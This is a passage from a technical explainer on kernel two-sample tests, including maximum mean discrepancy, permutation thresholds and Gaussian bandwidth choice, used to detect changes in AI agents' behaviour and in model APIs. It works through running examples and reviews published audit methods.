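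An operator who doesn't know which feature will change can test several, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten features and an overall threshold of 5%, each test needs a p-value below 0.5%. In the mixture experiment, testing several features with this correction detected every four-point difference but no three-point ones. It was slightly less sensitive than testing word count alone, but word count's advantage became clear only after the experiment.

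Separate tests on each feature also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of an agent's runs start with a search and the other half with the shell. Before an update, the runs that start with the shell are long and those that start with a search are short, and after the update this is reversed. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so a chi-squared test on the first tool and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on length would both detect no change. The operator could treat each combination of tool and length as a category, but with text there are far too many combinations to count.

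### From similarities to a distance

Kernel tests avoid counting combinations by comparing runs in pairs. A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two data points are. If the agent hasn't changed, an earlier run should on average be as similar to a later run as to another earlier run. A change should tend to make runs more similar to others from their own period than to runs from the other period.

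Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, measure this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent draws from the reference distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ independent draws from the current distribution $Q$. The squared MMD adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

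$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

To see why this is a distance, it helps to think of the kernel as a product of vectors. Every valid kernel corresponds to some rule $\varphi$ that turns a data point into a vector, such that $k(x,y)$ is the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$. Write $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ for the average vectors under the two distributions. The average similarity within $P$ is then the inner product of $\mu_P$ with itself, and the average similarity between $P$ and $Q$ is the inner product of $\mu_P$ with $\mu_Q$. The formula becomes

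$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert\mu_P\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_Q\rVert^2 - 2\langle\mu_P,\mu_Q\rangle = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$$

The MMD is therefore the distance between two average vectors and cannot be negative. For some kernels the vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but the operator only needs to compute the similarities $k$.

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. Any function $f$ that assigns a number to each run has an average under $P$ and an average under $Q$. The MMD is the largest difference between these averages over a class of functions determined by the kernel, with a limit on the functions' size to keep the difference from growing without bound. Gretton and colleagues call the function that achieves this maximum the witness function. Up to scaling, its value at a run is the run's average similarity to $P$ minus its average similarity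 to $Q$. An operator can use it to find the runs most typical of one period and least typical of the other, and read those first.

### The running example

The true distributions are unknown, so the operator estimates the averages from $m$ reference runs and $n$ current runs. The simplest estimator averages over all pairs, including each run paired with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

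This estimator is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. The unbiased version leaves out the self-pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

For first tool calls, a natural kernel equals 1 if two runs start with the same tool and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within a sample is then the probability that two runs picked at random from it start with the same tool. For the earlier runs, this is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, including pairs of a run with itself.

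| Quantity | With self-pairs | Without self-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within earlier runs | 0.3800 | 0.3769 |
| Average similarity within later runs | 0.3400 | 0.3367 |
| Average similarity between periods | 0.3500 | 0.3500 |
| Squared MMD | 0.0200 | 0.0136 |

The two estimates differ because of self-pairs, in which a run is compared with itself. Each sample of 200 runs has 40,000 ordered pairs, including 200 self-pairs, which always score 1 because both members start with the same tool. These self-pairs raise each within-sample average by about 0.003. The comparison between periods has no self-pairs, so its average doesn't rise to offset the increase.

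The biased estimate averages above zero even when the agent has not changed. If both samples came from an agent with the tool rates of all 400 runs combined, it would average 0.0065. With 20 runs in each sample, it would average 0.065, more than three times the 0.0200 in the table. A biased estimate is therefore hard to interpret without the sample sizes. The unbiased estimate averages zero for an unchanged agent, so it must sometimes be negative. For example, it would be −0.006 if both samples had exactly the same tool counts as the earlier runs. When the samples are the same size, both estimators give the same p-value in a permutation test.

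With the same-tool kernel, the biased squared MMD is also the sum of the squared differences in tool frequencies, here $0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The witness function is positive for search, zero for edit and negative for the shell. Wang and colleagues use this kernel in AgentProv, except that two tool choices score 1 only if they were also made in response to the same template. The statistic then splits into one term per template, so the auditor can see which templates contributed most to a rejection.

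Unlike chi-squared, the squared MMD gives no extra weight to rare tools. Suppose a file-deletion tool goes from 1% to 4% of first calls (2 runs to 8). This adds 0.0009 to the squared MMD, while the shell's rise from 20% to 30% adds 0.01. The same two changes add nearly equal amounts to chi-squared, 3.6 and 4.0. An operator who uses a kernel but is worried about rare actions could have it give a higher score when two runs match on one of those actions.

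### When an MMD of zero means equal distributions

If $P$ and $Q$ are equal, the MMD is zero with any kernel. The converse holds only for characteristic kernels, which always give different distributions different average vectors. The same-tool kernel is characteristic on a finite list of tools, because its average vector is the list of tool frequencies, which fully describes the distribution. The Gaussian kernel, which scores two vectors by how close they are relative to its bandwidth, is also characteristic.

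Other kernels discard information. If the kernel is the product of two numbers, the MMD compares only the averages of the two distributions. A polynomial kernel of degree two compares averages and variances. Gretton and colleagues note that it therefore cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same average and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur. An operator who applied it to run length could miss an update that produced a few extremely long runs and made the others more alike, if the average and variance stayed the same.

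Given enough runs, a test with a characteristic kernel will detect any difference that appears in the data the operator extracted from them. However, Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

### Kernels for text and action sequences

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares three kernels designed for language model replies, which are sequences of tokens. The kernels also work on sequences of tool calls. The exact-match kernel scores 1 if two sequences are identical and 0 otherwise. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where they match. The all-substrings kernel takes every unbroken stretch that occurs in both sequences, multiplies its counts in the two, and adds up the products.

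The two runs from the previous section show the difference. Run A was search, edit, shell, edit, and run B was search, shell, edit, edit.

| Kernel | A compared with B | A compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 |
| Hamming | 2 | 4 |
| All substrings | 7 | 12 |

The runs agree at the first and last positions, so the Hamming score is 2. The all-substrings score is 7. Search and shell each occur once in both runs, which adds 1 point each, and edit occurs twice in both, which adds 4. The only longer substring the runs share is "shell, edit", which adds 1.

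The exact-match and all-substrings kernels are characteristic, but the Hamming kernel isn't. The Hamming kernel's average vector lists how often each token or tool appears at each position, but not which ones occur together. Suppose half of an agent's runs used to be a search followed by an edit, and half an edit followed by a search. After an update, half are two searches and half are two edits. Each tool still appears half the time at both positions, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though none of the old sequences occur after the update.

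Gao and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Hamming kernel, because a characteristic kernel can need far too many samples. Two long replies are almost never identical, for example, and if no reply occurs twice, the exact-match kernel scores every pair zero and the test cannot detect a difference.

### The Model Equality Testing simulations

To measure the power of each kernel, Gao and colleagues simulated audits of models with known changes. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked a model to continue each for up to 50 tokens. The reference was the model with its published weights at full 32-bit precision. The alternatives stored the weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own output. Each kernel compared only replies to the same prompt. The researchers ran 100 simulated audits for each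 alternative and repeated this with ten sets of passages.

With an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 replies in each sample, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. It needed the fewest replies of the five tests compared. Two of the five treat every distinct reply as a separate category. On Wikipedia text from Llama-3 8B, the exact-match kernel detected 4-bit weights and watermarks in only about 5% of audits. On programming tasks, it detected 4-bit weights in 77% of audits, perhaps because short pieces of code repeat more often.

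The median conceals large differences between models. The table gives the Hamming test's power for the five models in the main simulations.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |

The test rejected in 4% to 7% of audits when the model was unchanged, so its 8% power against the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B means it could barely detect that version. It was also weak against 16-bit weights for the models as a group, and its power grew only slowly with more replies, whereas other tests eventually reached full power against 16-bit weights. The change must therefore affect which complete replies occur while leaving the frequencies at each position almost the same.

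The test's power also depended on the unit of comparison. Many APIs return finished text instead of tokens, so Gao and colleagues repeated the test on sequences of about 1,000 characters. For Llama-3 8B, power to detect 4-bit weights fell from 93% to 38%, and using five times as many samples raised it to about 100%. A single extra word shifts the position of every later character, which probably explains part of the loss in power.

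A kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, should be less affected by such shifts. Gao and colleagues tried one that scores $e^{-d}$ for a distance $d$, but a test using it detected 4-bit weights in Llama-3 8B only 15% of the time. This is probably because the score falls too quickly. At 30 edits it is below $10^{-13}$, so the kernel behaves almost like exact match. A kernel whose score fell more gradually might have performed much better.

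All these models date from 2024, and the simulations cover single replies. An agent's run can be far longer than 50 tokens, and one extra tool call near the start would misalign everything after it. An operator using a Hamming kernel would do better to compare short sequences of tool names, or corresponding steps, than the full text of runs.

Later tests get more information from each query. The rank-based uniformity test uses both the reference model's replies and its probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers found it more powerful than Model Equality Testing against the substitutions they tried. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also considers a provider that swaps the model on only some requests, and uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic so the provider can't single them out. The test's drawback, as *DiFR* (2025) explains,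 is that the auditor needs the reference model's internal scores for each token. Model Equality Testing needs only replies from the API and the reference model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reduces the output needed per query to a single token. The auditor sends the same prompt many times to both systems and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens, so the test works only with APIs that return them. The method averages each token's log-probability over the repetitions, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two systems. APIs return only the top few tokens, so if a token is missing from one response, the method substitutes the lowest value in that response. The method of Chauvin and colleagues also uses one token per query. Both methods suit an operator who wants a cheap way to check whether the model has changed, but neither measures what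 an agent does over a whole run.

### Three alternatives to a kernel test

The energy distance uses distances between data points in place of similarities. For a distance $d(x,y)$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(x,x')] - \mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$$

If the distance between two runs is 0 when they start with the same tool and 1 when they don't, the running example gives $2(0.65) - 0.62 - 0.66 = 0.02$, which equals the biased squared MMD. They match because, for suitable distances, the energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel, up to a constant factor. With straight-line distance between vectors, the energy distance is zero only if the distributions are equal, provided average distances are finite. It has no bandwidth to set, which makes it convenient for embeddings, but the units still matter. If one coordinate is the number of characters in a run and another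 is the number of steps, the character count will dominate unless the operator rescales the coordinates.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell earlier runs from later ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab, 2017) studies this type of test. The operator trains the classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the samples are the same size and nothing has changed, the expected accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Significantly higher accuracy is evidence of a change.

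In the running example, the best possible classifier would label runs that start with a search as earlier and runs that start with the shell as later, and guess for runs that start with an edit. If the observed rates were the true ones, it would be right 55% of the time. Suppose the operator trains a classifier on half the runs and it gets 110 of the remaining 200 right. Guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the test would not reject at the 5% level, although a chi-squared test on all 400 runs would. The classifier test has less power because it uses half the runs for training and because accuracy doesn't measure how confident each prediction was.

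The approach is more attractive for complex data, because a classifier can learn which features differ without the operator designing a kernel. It will also learn any irrelevant feature that separates the periods, such as the dates in raw logs, so the operator should check which features it uses before interpreting a rejection.

The simplest comparison of embeddings uses only their averages. *Recursive Governance* embeds each run's written reasoning and averages the vectors of a validated reference sample to obtain $g$. It compares this with the average $p$ of the latest 100 runs by their cosine distance:

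$$D = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The paper sets the threshold by repeatedly drawing two samples from the validated runs and computing $D$ for each pair. These samples need to be the same sizes as those used in monitoring, which for the highest-risk agents compares a reference sample of 500 runs with a sample of 100. Splitting the reference sample into two halves of 250 made the threshold too low, because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. About 90% of comparisons for unchanged agents exceeded that threshold. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

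With that threshold, the method flagged all seven simulated agents whose reasoning had drifted and none of the ten whose reasoning had not. But the vectors were synthetic, and the simulated drift moved the average in a new direction, which is the kind of change cosine distance measures.

The cosine distance between average embeddings misses any change that leaves the direction of the average the same. Suppose an agent's reasoning always has the embedding $(1, 0)$, but after an update, half the runs have an embedding 60 degrees to one side and half 60 degrees to the other. The new average is $(0.5, 0)$, which points the same way, so the cosine distance is zero even though the reasoning has changed in every run. The straight-line distance between the averages is 0.5, so it would reveal this change. It would still miss a change that leaves the average the same, such as a move from those two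 embeddings to a mixture of 75% at $(1, 0)$ and 25% at $(-1, 0)$. A Gaussian kernel on the same vectors can detect both changes if its bandwidth suits the data.

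## Setting the alarm threshold by permutation

The running example gave a squared MMD of 0.0200. To decide whether to raise an alarm, the operator needs to know how large a value an unchanged agent would produce by chance. For Pearson's chi-squared, they can look this up in a standard table. No such table exists for the MMD, because its chance variation depends on the kernel and on the agent's behaviour distribution, which the operator doesn't know. They can instead get the threshold from the runs themselves with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the sample labels and recomputes the statistic.

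### Shuffling the labels

Before looking at the results, the operator chooses a statistic, a number of shuffles $B$ and a limit on false alarms such as 5%. The test then has six steps:

1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as collected, and call it $t_0$.
2. Pool all $m+n$ runs and remove their labels.
3. Pick $m$ of the pooled runs at random, label them "reference", and label the other $n$ "current".
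4. Compute the statistic for these relabelled samples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $B$ shuffles, and count the number $b$ whose statistic is at least $t_0$.
6. Calculate the p-value, $(1+b)/(1+B)$, and reject the null hypothesis if it is no higher than the limit.

In the running example, 100 of the 400 runs start with the shell. Each shuffle splits the 400 runs at random into two new samples of 200. The shell rates of the new samples differ by 10 percentage points or more in about 2.8% of shuffles, and the squared MMD over all three tools is 0.0200 or more in about 4.7%. With a very large number of shuffles, these percentages would be the p-values of the two statistics.

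The main drawback is computing time. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that users typically choose between 100 and 1,000 shuffles, and that 200 shuffles require computing the statistic 201 times. It proposes a test that needs no shuffles and runs hundreds of times faster, but has less power. This is rarely worthwhile for agents, because making up for the lost power requires more runs, and a run usually takes far more computing time than a shuffle. The operator can also compute the similarity of every pair of runs once and store the results, so that a shuffle changes only which similarities go into which average.

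### A complete example with eight runs

When there are few runs, the operator can try every relabelling instead of drawing some at random. Suppose an agent makes 2, 3, 3 and 4 shell calls in four reference runs, and 5, 6, 7 and 9 in four current runs. The averages are 3 and 6.75, a gap of 3.75. There are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to choose which four runs to label as the reference.

Only two of the 70 labellings give a gap of at least 3.75 in either direction, the real one and the one that swaps the names of the two samples. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, and the test rejects at the 5% level.

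The next largest gap, 3.25, arises when the runs with 4 and 5 calls swap samples. Four labellings give a gap at least that large, so its p-value would be 4/70, or about 0.057. With these eight values, the test can therefore reject only for the most extreme split, and its true false-alarm rate is 2.9% instead of 5%. With three runs per sample, there are only 20 labellings and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. With 200 runs per sample, the number of labellings has 120 digits, so the operator has to draw shuffles at random.

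### Why the guarantee holds at any sample size

If the agent has not changed and its runs are independent, the pooled runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Given the eight values above without their labels, each of the 70 labellings is therefore equally likely to be the real one.

Now give every labelling $g$ the p-value it would have received if it had been the real one. With $N$ labellings in total and $T(g)$ as the statistic for labelling $g$, this is

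$$p(g) = \frac{\#\{h : T(h) \ge T(g)\}}{N}$$

If we rank the labellings from the largest statistic to the smallest, the one in place $k$ has a p-value of at least $k/N$, so at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them have a p-value of $\alpha$ or less. Since the real labelling is equally likely to be any of the $N$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for every set of pooled runs, so it also holds on average.

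The argument holds for any kernel, any number of runs and any behaviour distribution. Four runs per sample control false alarms as reliably as 400, but they detect far fewer changes.

The same result holds for random shuffles if the real labelling counts as one of them. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove this in *Exact testing with random permutations* and identify a condition that earlier arguments had left out. The shuffles must come from a group, which is a set where applying one shuffle after another gives a shuffle in the set, and every shuffle can be undone by a shuffle in the set. The set of all possible shuffles is a group.

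"Balanced" permutations, in which each new sample takes exactly half its runs from each original sample, do not form a group, and they cause too many false alarms. The equal mix cancels any chance difference between the originals, which makes the shuffled distances too small. In the eight-run example, 36 of the 70 labellings are balanced, and the largest gap among them is 1.75.

An operator who can easily generate new reference runs can use them to set the threshold instead of shuffling. In most of their simulations, Gao and colleagues did this by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and computing the test statistic each time. They note that permutation avoids the extra samples but may have less power, and they found the same trends with both methods. Generating new runs requires the reference system to still be available, so this approach rarely suits a comparison with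 last month's agent.

### Counting the shuffles correctly

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why $b/B$, the share of shuffles that reach the observed statistic, is too small as a p-value. This share estimates the p-value that all possible labellings would give, but does not account for the error in that estimate. It can even be zero, which is impossible in a full enumeration because the real labelling always reaches its own statistic.

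If nothing has changed and there are no ties, the observed statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ statistics, so $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $B$. With 50 shuffles, $b/B$ is at most 5% when $b$ is 0, 1 or 2, which happens with probability 3/51, or 5.9%. The corrected p-value is at most 5% only when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/51, or 3.9%.

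| Number of shuffles | False-alarm rate with $b/B$ | False-alarm rate with $(1+b)/(1+B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

These errors are small for a single test, but they grow relative to the threshold as it gets stricter. Suppose an operator tests ten features with 100 shuffles each and uses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.5%. With $b/B$, a feature passes that threshold whenever $b$ is zero, which happens by chance 1% of the time, twice as often as intended. The corrected p-value can't fall below 1/101, so it would never lead to a rejection. The operator would need at least 199 shuffles to make one possible. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them differed, and no correction for multiple tests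 would remove them.

The corrected formula counts the observed statistic among the shuffled ones. This works for limiting false alarms, which can occur only when the null hypothesis is true, because the observed and shuffled statistics then have the same distribution. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports that the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso object to including the observed statistic because the distributions match only in that case. If the agent has changed, including it raises the p-value by at most $1/(B+1)$, which slightly reduces power.

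Too few shuffles can also make the decision depend on luck. In the running example, about 4.7% of all labellings reach the observed squared MMD. With 999 random shuffles, $b$ would average 47 and typically vary by about 7. The test rejects when $b$ is 49 or less, so it would reject in roughly two thirds of attempts on the same data. With 99,999 shuffles, it would reject almost every time. The operator should fix the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance, so that nobody can rerun the test until it gives the result they prefer.

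### A monitoring system with too many false alarms

Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, reports higher false-alarm rates than these formulas allow. The paper describes a cloud system for monitoring AI models, which includes a service that computes an approximate MMD on embeddings. Yang tested it on simulated 768-dimensional embeddings, using samples of 500. When nothing had changed, a test at the 5% level rejected 10% of the time with 50 shuffles and 7% of the time with 200. Yang attributes the 10% to "discretization", meaning that 50 shuffles can produce only a few distinct p-values.

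Discreteness cannot explain a rate of 10%. In the table, 50 shuffles give a rate of 5.9% with the uncorrected formula and 3.9% with the corrected one. Yang probably used the uncorrected formula, because the results include p-values below 0.001, and with the default 200 shuffles the smallest possible corrected p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Using the uncorrected formula accounts for less than one of the five excess percentage points.

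Chance may explain some of the rest. Yang gives the number of trials for a separate bandwidth experiment (200 per setting) but not for the shuffle experiment. If the true rate were 5.9%, the observed rate would be 10% or higher about 1.5% of the time with 200 trials, and about 7% of the time with 100. The 7% rate with 200 shuffles is unremarkable, since 200 trials would give a rate at least that high about one time in five.

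In the bandwidth experiment, false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 8.5%. Each rate comes from 200 trials and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a slightly faulty test from a correct one. About 2,000 trials would reduce this to 0.5 points. Until someone repeats the experiment at that scale, a software error remains as plausible as chance as an explanation for the higher rates.

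### Steps are not independent

The guarantee fails if the shuffled items are not exchangeable. With agents, this happens most often when testers shuffle individual steps, because steps in the same run depend on one another.

Suppose a sample has 20 runs of 50 steps, and the correlation between any two steps in the same run is 0.2. The equivalent number of independent steps is

$$\frac{20 \times 50}{1 + (50-1)\times 0.2} = \frac{1{,}000}{10.8} \approx 93$$

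The share of shell calls in such a sample has 10.8 times the variance it would have with 1,000 independent steps. A test that shuffles steps does not account for this extra variance. At a nominal 5% level, it would raise a false alarm in about 55% of comparisons between two such samples from an unchanged agent.

Shuffling whole runs solves this problem. The operator can reduce each run to one data point, such as its share of shell calls, or use a kernel that compares complete runs. With twenty runs per sample, there are still about 138 billion ways to divide the runs between the two samples. In genetics, Phipson and Smyth similarly recommend shuffling the biological samples rather than the genes measured in each one, because genes are not independent of one another.

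Sometimes even the agents within a run are not independent. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much agents' answers to a short personality questionnaire drift over a run. Because agents in the same run share a history and influence one another, it averages the drift over all agents in each run, then compares conditions by going through every way of assigning the condition labels to runs.

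Runs can depend on one another too. If an agent keeps a memory between runs, or one customer supplies thirty similar tasks, the operator should shuffle whole sessions or whole customers. This leaves fewer units to shuffle, and with very few units a rejection may be impossible, as in the eight-run example.

### Shuffling within tasks

An operator who gives both versions of an agent the same probes can restrict the shuffles to runs on the same probe. In AgentProv, Wang and colleagues do this 1,000 times, shuffling the labels separately within each template. The real samples contain 50 tool choices per template. Mixing labels across templates would give the shuffled samples unequal numbers from each template, and this extra variation would make the threshold too high and reduce the test's power.

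Restricted shuffles are even more useful for live runs. In the earlier example, the shell rate rose from 20% to 30% only because debugging had grown from a third of the tasks to two thirds. An ordinary shuffle would give a p-value of about 2.8% and suggest that the agent had changed. If the operator shuffles debugging runs and other runs separately, every shuffled "current" sample keeps its two-thirds share of debugging. The shuffled gaps then average about 10 percentage points, and about half are at least as large as the observed gap, so the test does not reject.

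*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure deployment environments, matches two models' results by task and shuffles the model labels in groups. Its tasks fall into 14 families, and tasks in a family share a workspace structure. For each task, the difference between the two models' results is 1, 0 or −1. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this difference, and the test reverses the signs for a whole family together to preserve the dependence among related tasks.

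Fourteen families allow $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ patterns of signs. The benchmark's specified procedure uses 20,000 random patterns, so trying every pattern once takes less computation and gives an exact p-value. In a comparison of Gemini-3.6-Flash with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, 24 patterns gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0015. For Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5, 9,728 patterns did, for a p-value of 0.59. An operator could compare last month's agent with this month's in the same way.

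### Runs that depend on time

Outages, server load and changes in a shared memory can make consecutive runs resemble one another. If this dependence is short-lived, the operator can divide the period into blocks, such as days, and shuffle whole blocks. To compare two weeks, they could swap each pair of matching weekdays, such as the two Mondays, or leave it in place. The seven pairs allow 128 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 1.6%. Larger blocks preserve more of the dependence between runs but allow fewer arrangements.

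When no natural blocks exist, the operator can use the wild bootstrap, which leaves the runs in order and multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, applied it to the MMD. With $n$ runs in each sample, pair the $i$-th reference run $x_i$ with the $i$-th current run $y_i$ and define

$$h_{ij} = \big[k(x_i,x_j) - k(x_i,y_j)\big] + \big[k(y_i,y_j) - k(y_i,x_j)\big]$$

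The average of $h_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$ is the biased squared MMD. To imitate its chance variation, the method generates a series of weights $W_1, \dots, W_n$ and computes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} W_i W_j\, h_{ij}, \qquad W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\, W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

where each $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The operator repeats this many times with new weights and rejects if the observed squared MMD exceeds 95% of the results.

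The number $\ell$ controls how slowly the weights change. With $\ell = 5$, weights five runs apart have a correlation of 0.37. Runs close in time therefore get similar weights, which preserves the effect of their dependence on the statistic. Weights for distant runs are almost unrelated.

The wild bootstrap has a weaker guarantee than a permutation test. Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches its target as the samples grow, but not that it meets the target with 200 runs. They assume that the dependence fades quickly and that each series has a distribution that doesn't change over time. An agent that keeps learning from its memory would violate the second assumption. The operator must also choose $\ell$, and if it is too small, the bootstrap treats the runs as nearly independent.

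### Choosing settings without breaking the test

Most tests have settings, such as the bandwidth of a kernel or the features to include. The proof above requires the test to treat every labelling the same way. Settings chosen from the pooled runs without looking at the labels meet this requirement, because shuffling the labels would not change them. For example, it is safe to scale each feature by its spread in the pooled runs, or to build a list of tools from both samples combined.

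If a choice depends on the labels, the operator must repeat it in every shuffle or make it on separate data. Suppose the operator in the running example picked the shell because the table of first tool calls showed that its rate had changed by 10 points. The p-value of 2.8% would be misleading, since a similar change in search or edit would have led the operator to pick that tool instead. The correct procedure is to find the largest change among the three tools in every shuffle. That change reaches 10 points in about 10% of shuffles, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

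The problem grows with the number of options. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that choosing the kernel that best separates the two samples, then testing with it on the same data, rejects a true null hypothesis "far too often". Its remedy is to split each sample, choose the kernel on one part and run the permutation test on the other. This leaves fewer runs for the test, and if the part used to choose the kernel is too small, the choice may be poor.

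Other methods combine several kernels and use all the runs. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) merges the statistics from different kernels into one and recomputes it for every shuffle. The kernel weights must be fixed in advance or depend only on the pooled data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) describes a test that learns nothing from the data and combines its results over a fixed grid of settings.

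Software can break the rule unnoticed. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the documentation for a detector in the Alibi Detect library, describes an option that sets the bandwidth from the reference sample alone. This saves time when the operator makes many comparisons. But if the test also shuffles those reference runs, the bandwidth still depends on the original labels and the exact guarantee no longer applies. The effect is probably small for one bandwidth set from hundreds of runs. Setting the bandwidth from older reference runs that are not part of the test avoids the problem.

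### Comparing the reference with itself

The operator can check the whole procedure by applying it to two sets of reference runs, which should not differ. One way is to split the reference runs at random into two halves, run the complete test, and repeat with many new splits. A correct permutation test rejects in at most 5% of random splits, whatever the runs contain. Over 1,000 splits, a rate above about 6.4% points to a mistake, such as shuffling steps instead of runs or using the labels to choose a setting.

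Random splits cannot reveal dependence between runs over time, because they scatter each day's runs across both halves. To check for it, the operator should split the reference runs by time, as in real monitoring, with earlier runs on one side and later runs on the other. For example, 28 days of reference runs give 14 separate pairs of consecutive days. If the false alarm rate were truly 5%, four or more rejections in 14 independent comparisons would occur only about 0.4% of the time. If the operator sees that many, ordinary day-to-day variation is enough to set off the alarm, and the operator needs larger blocks or closer matching of tasks.

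A small number of comparisons gives only a rough check of a test's false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare each of 36 open-weight models and nine OpenAI models with itself, and the test produced no rejections in the 45 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, this result rules out false-alarm rates above 6.4% with 95% confidence, but a test with a true rate of 5% would produce no rejections about 10% of the time.

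## Choosing the kernel bandwidth in high dimensions

A permutation test keeps the false alarm rate within its limit with any kernel, but the kernel determines which changes the test can detect. With a poorly chosen kernel, the test fails to reject, just as it would if nothing had changed. The usual kernel for embeddings and other numeric vectors is the Gaussian, which has one setting, the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is wrong, the test can miss a change that affects every run.

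### The Gaussian kernel and its two extremes

If $r$ is the straight-line distance between two vectors $x$ and $y$, the Gaussian kernel scores their similarity as

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. Identical vectors score 1. Vectors one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and vectors three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

Papers and software write this kernel in different ways. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) defines it as $\exp(-r^2/\gamma^2)$, but also gives a formula for the MMD between two shifted Gaussian distributions that is correct only if the kernel has $2\gamma^2$ in the denominator. The Python library scikit-learn multiplies $r^2$ by a parameter called gamma, so a larger gamma makes the kernel narrower. A bandwidth copied from one convention to another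 can be wrong by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ or more. To check a program, the operator can evaluate the kernel on two points one bandwidth apart. The result is about 0.61 if the denominator is twice the squared bandwidth.

The similarity between any two different points approaches 0 as the bandwidth shrinks towards zero and 1 as the bandwidth grows. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, point out that the similarities contain no useful information at either extreme. When the bandwidth is slightly above the small extreme, the statistic depends mostly on a handful of unusually close pairs of runs.

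Just short of the large extreme, the test compares only averages. When $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances, $k(x,y) \approx 1 - r^2/2\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the squared MMD cancels the ones and leaves

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\lVert m_P - m_Q\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

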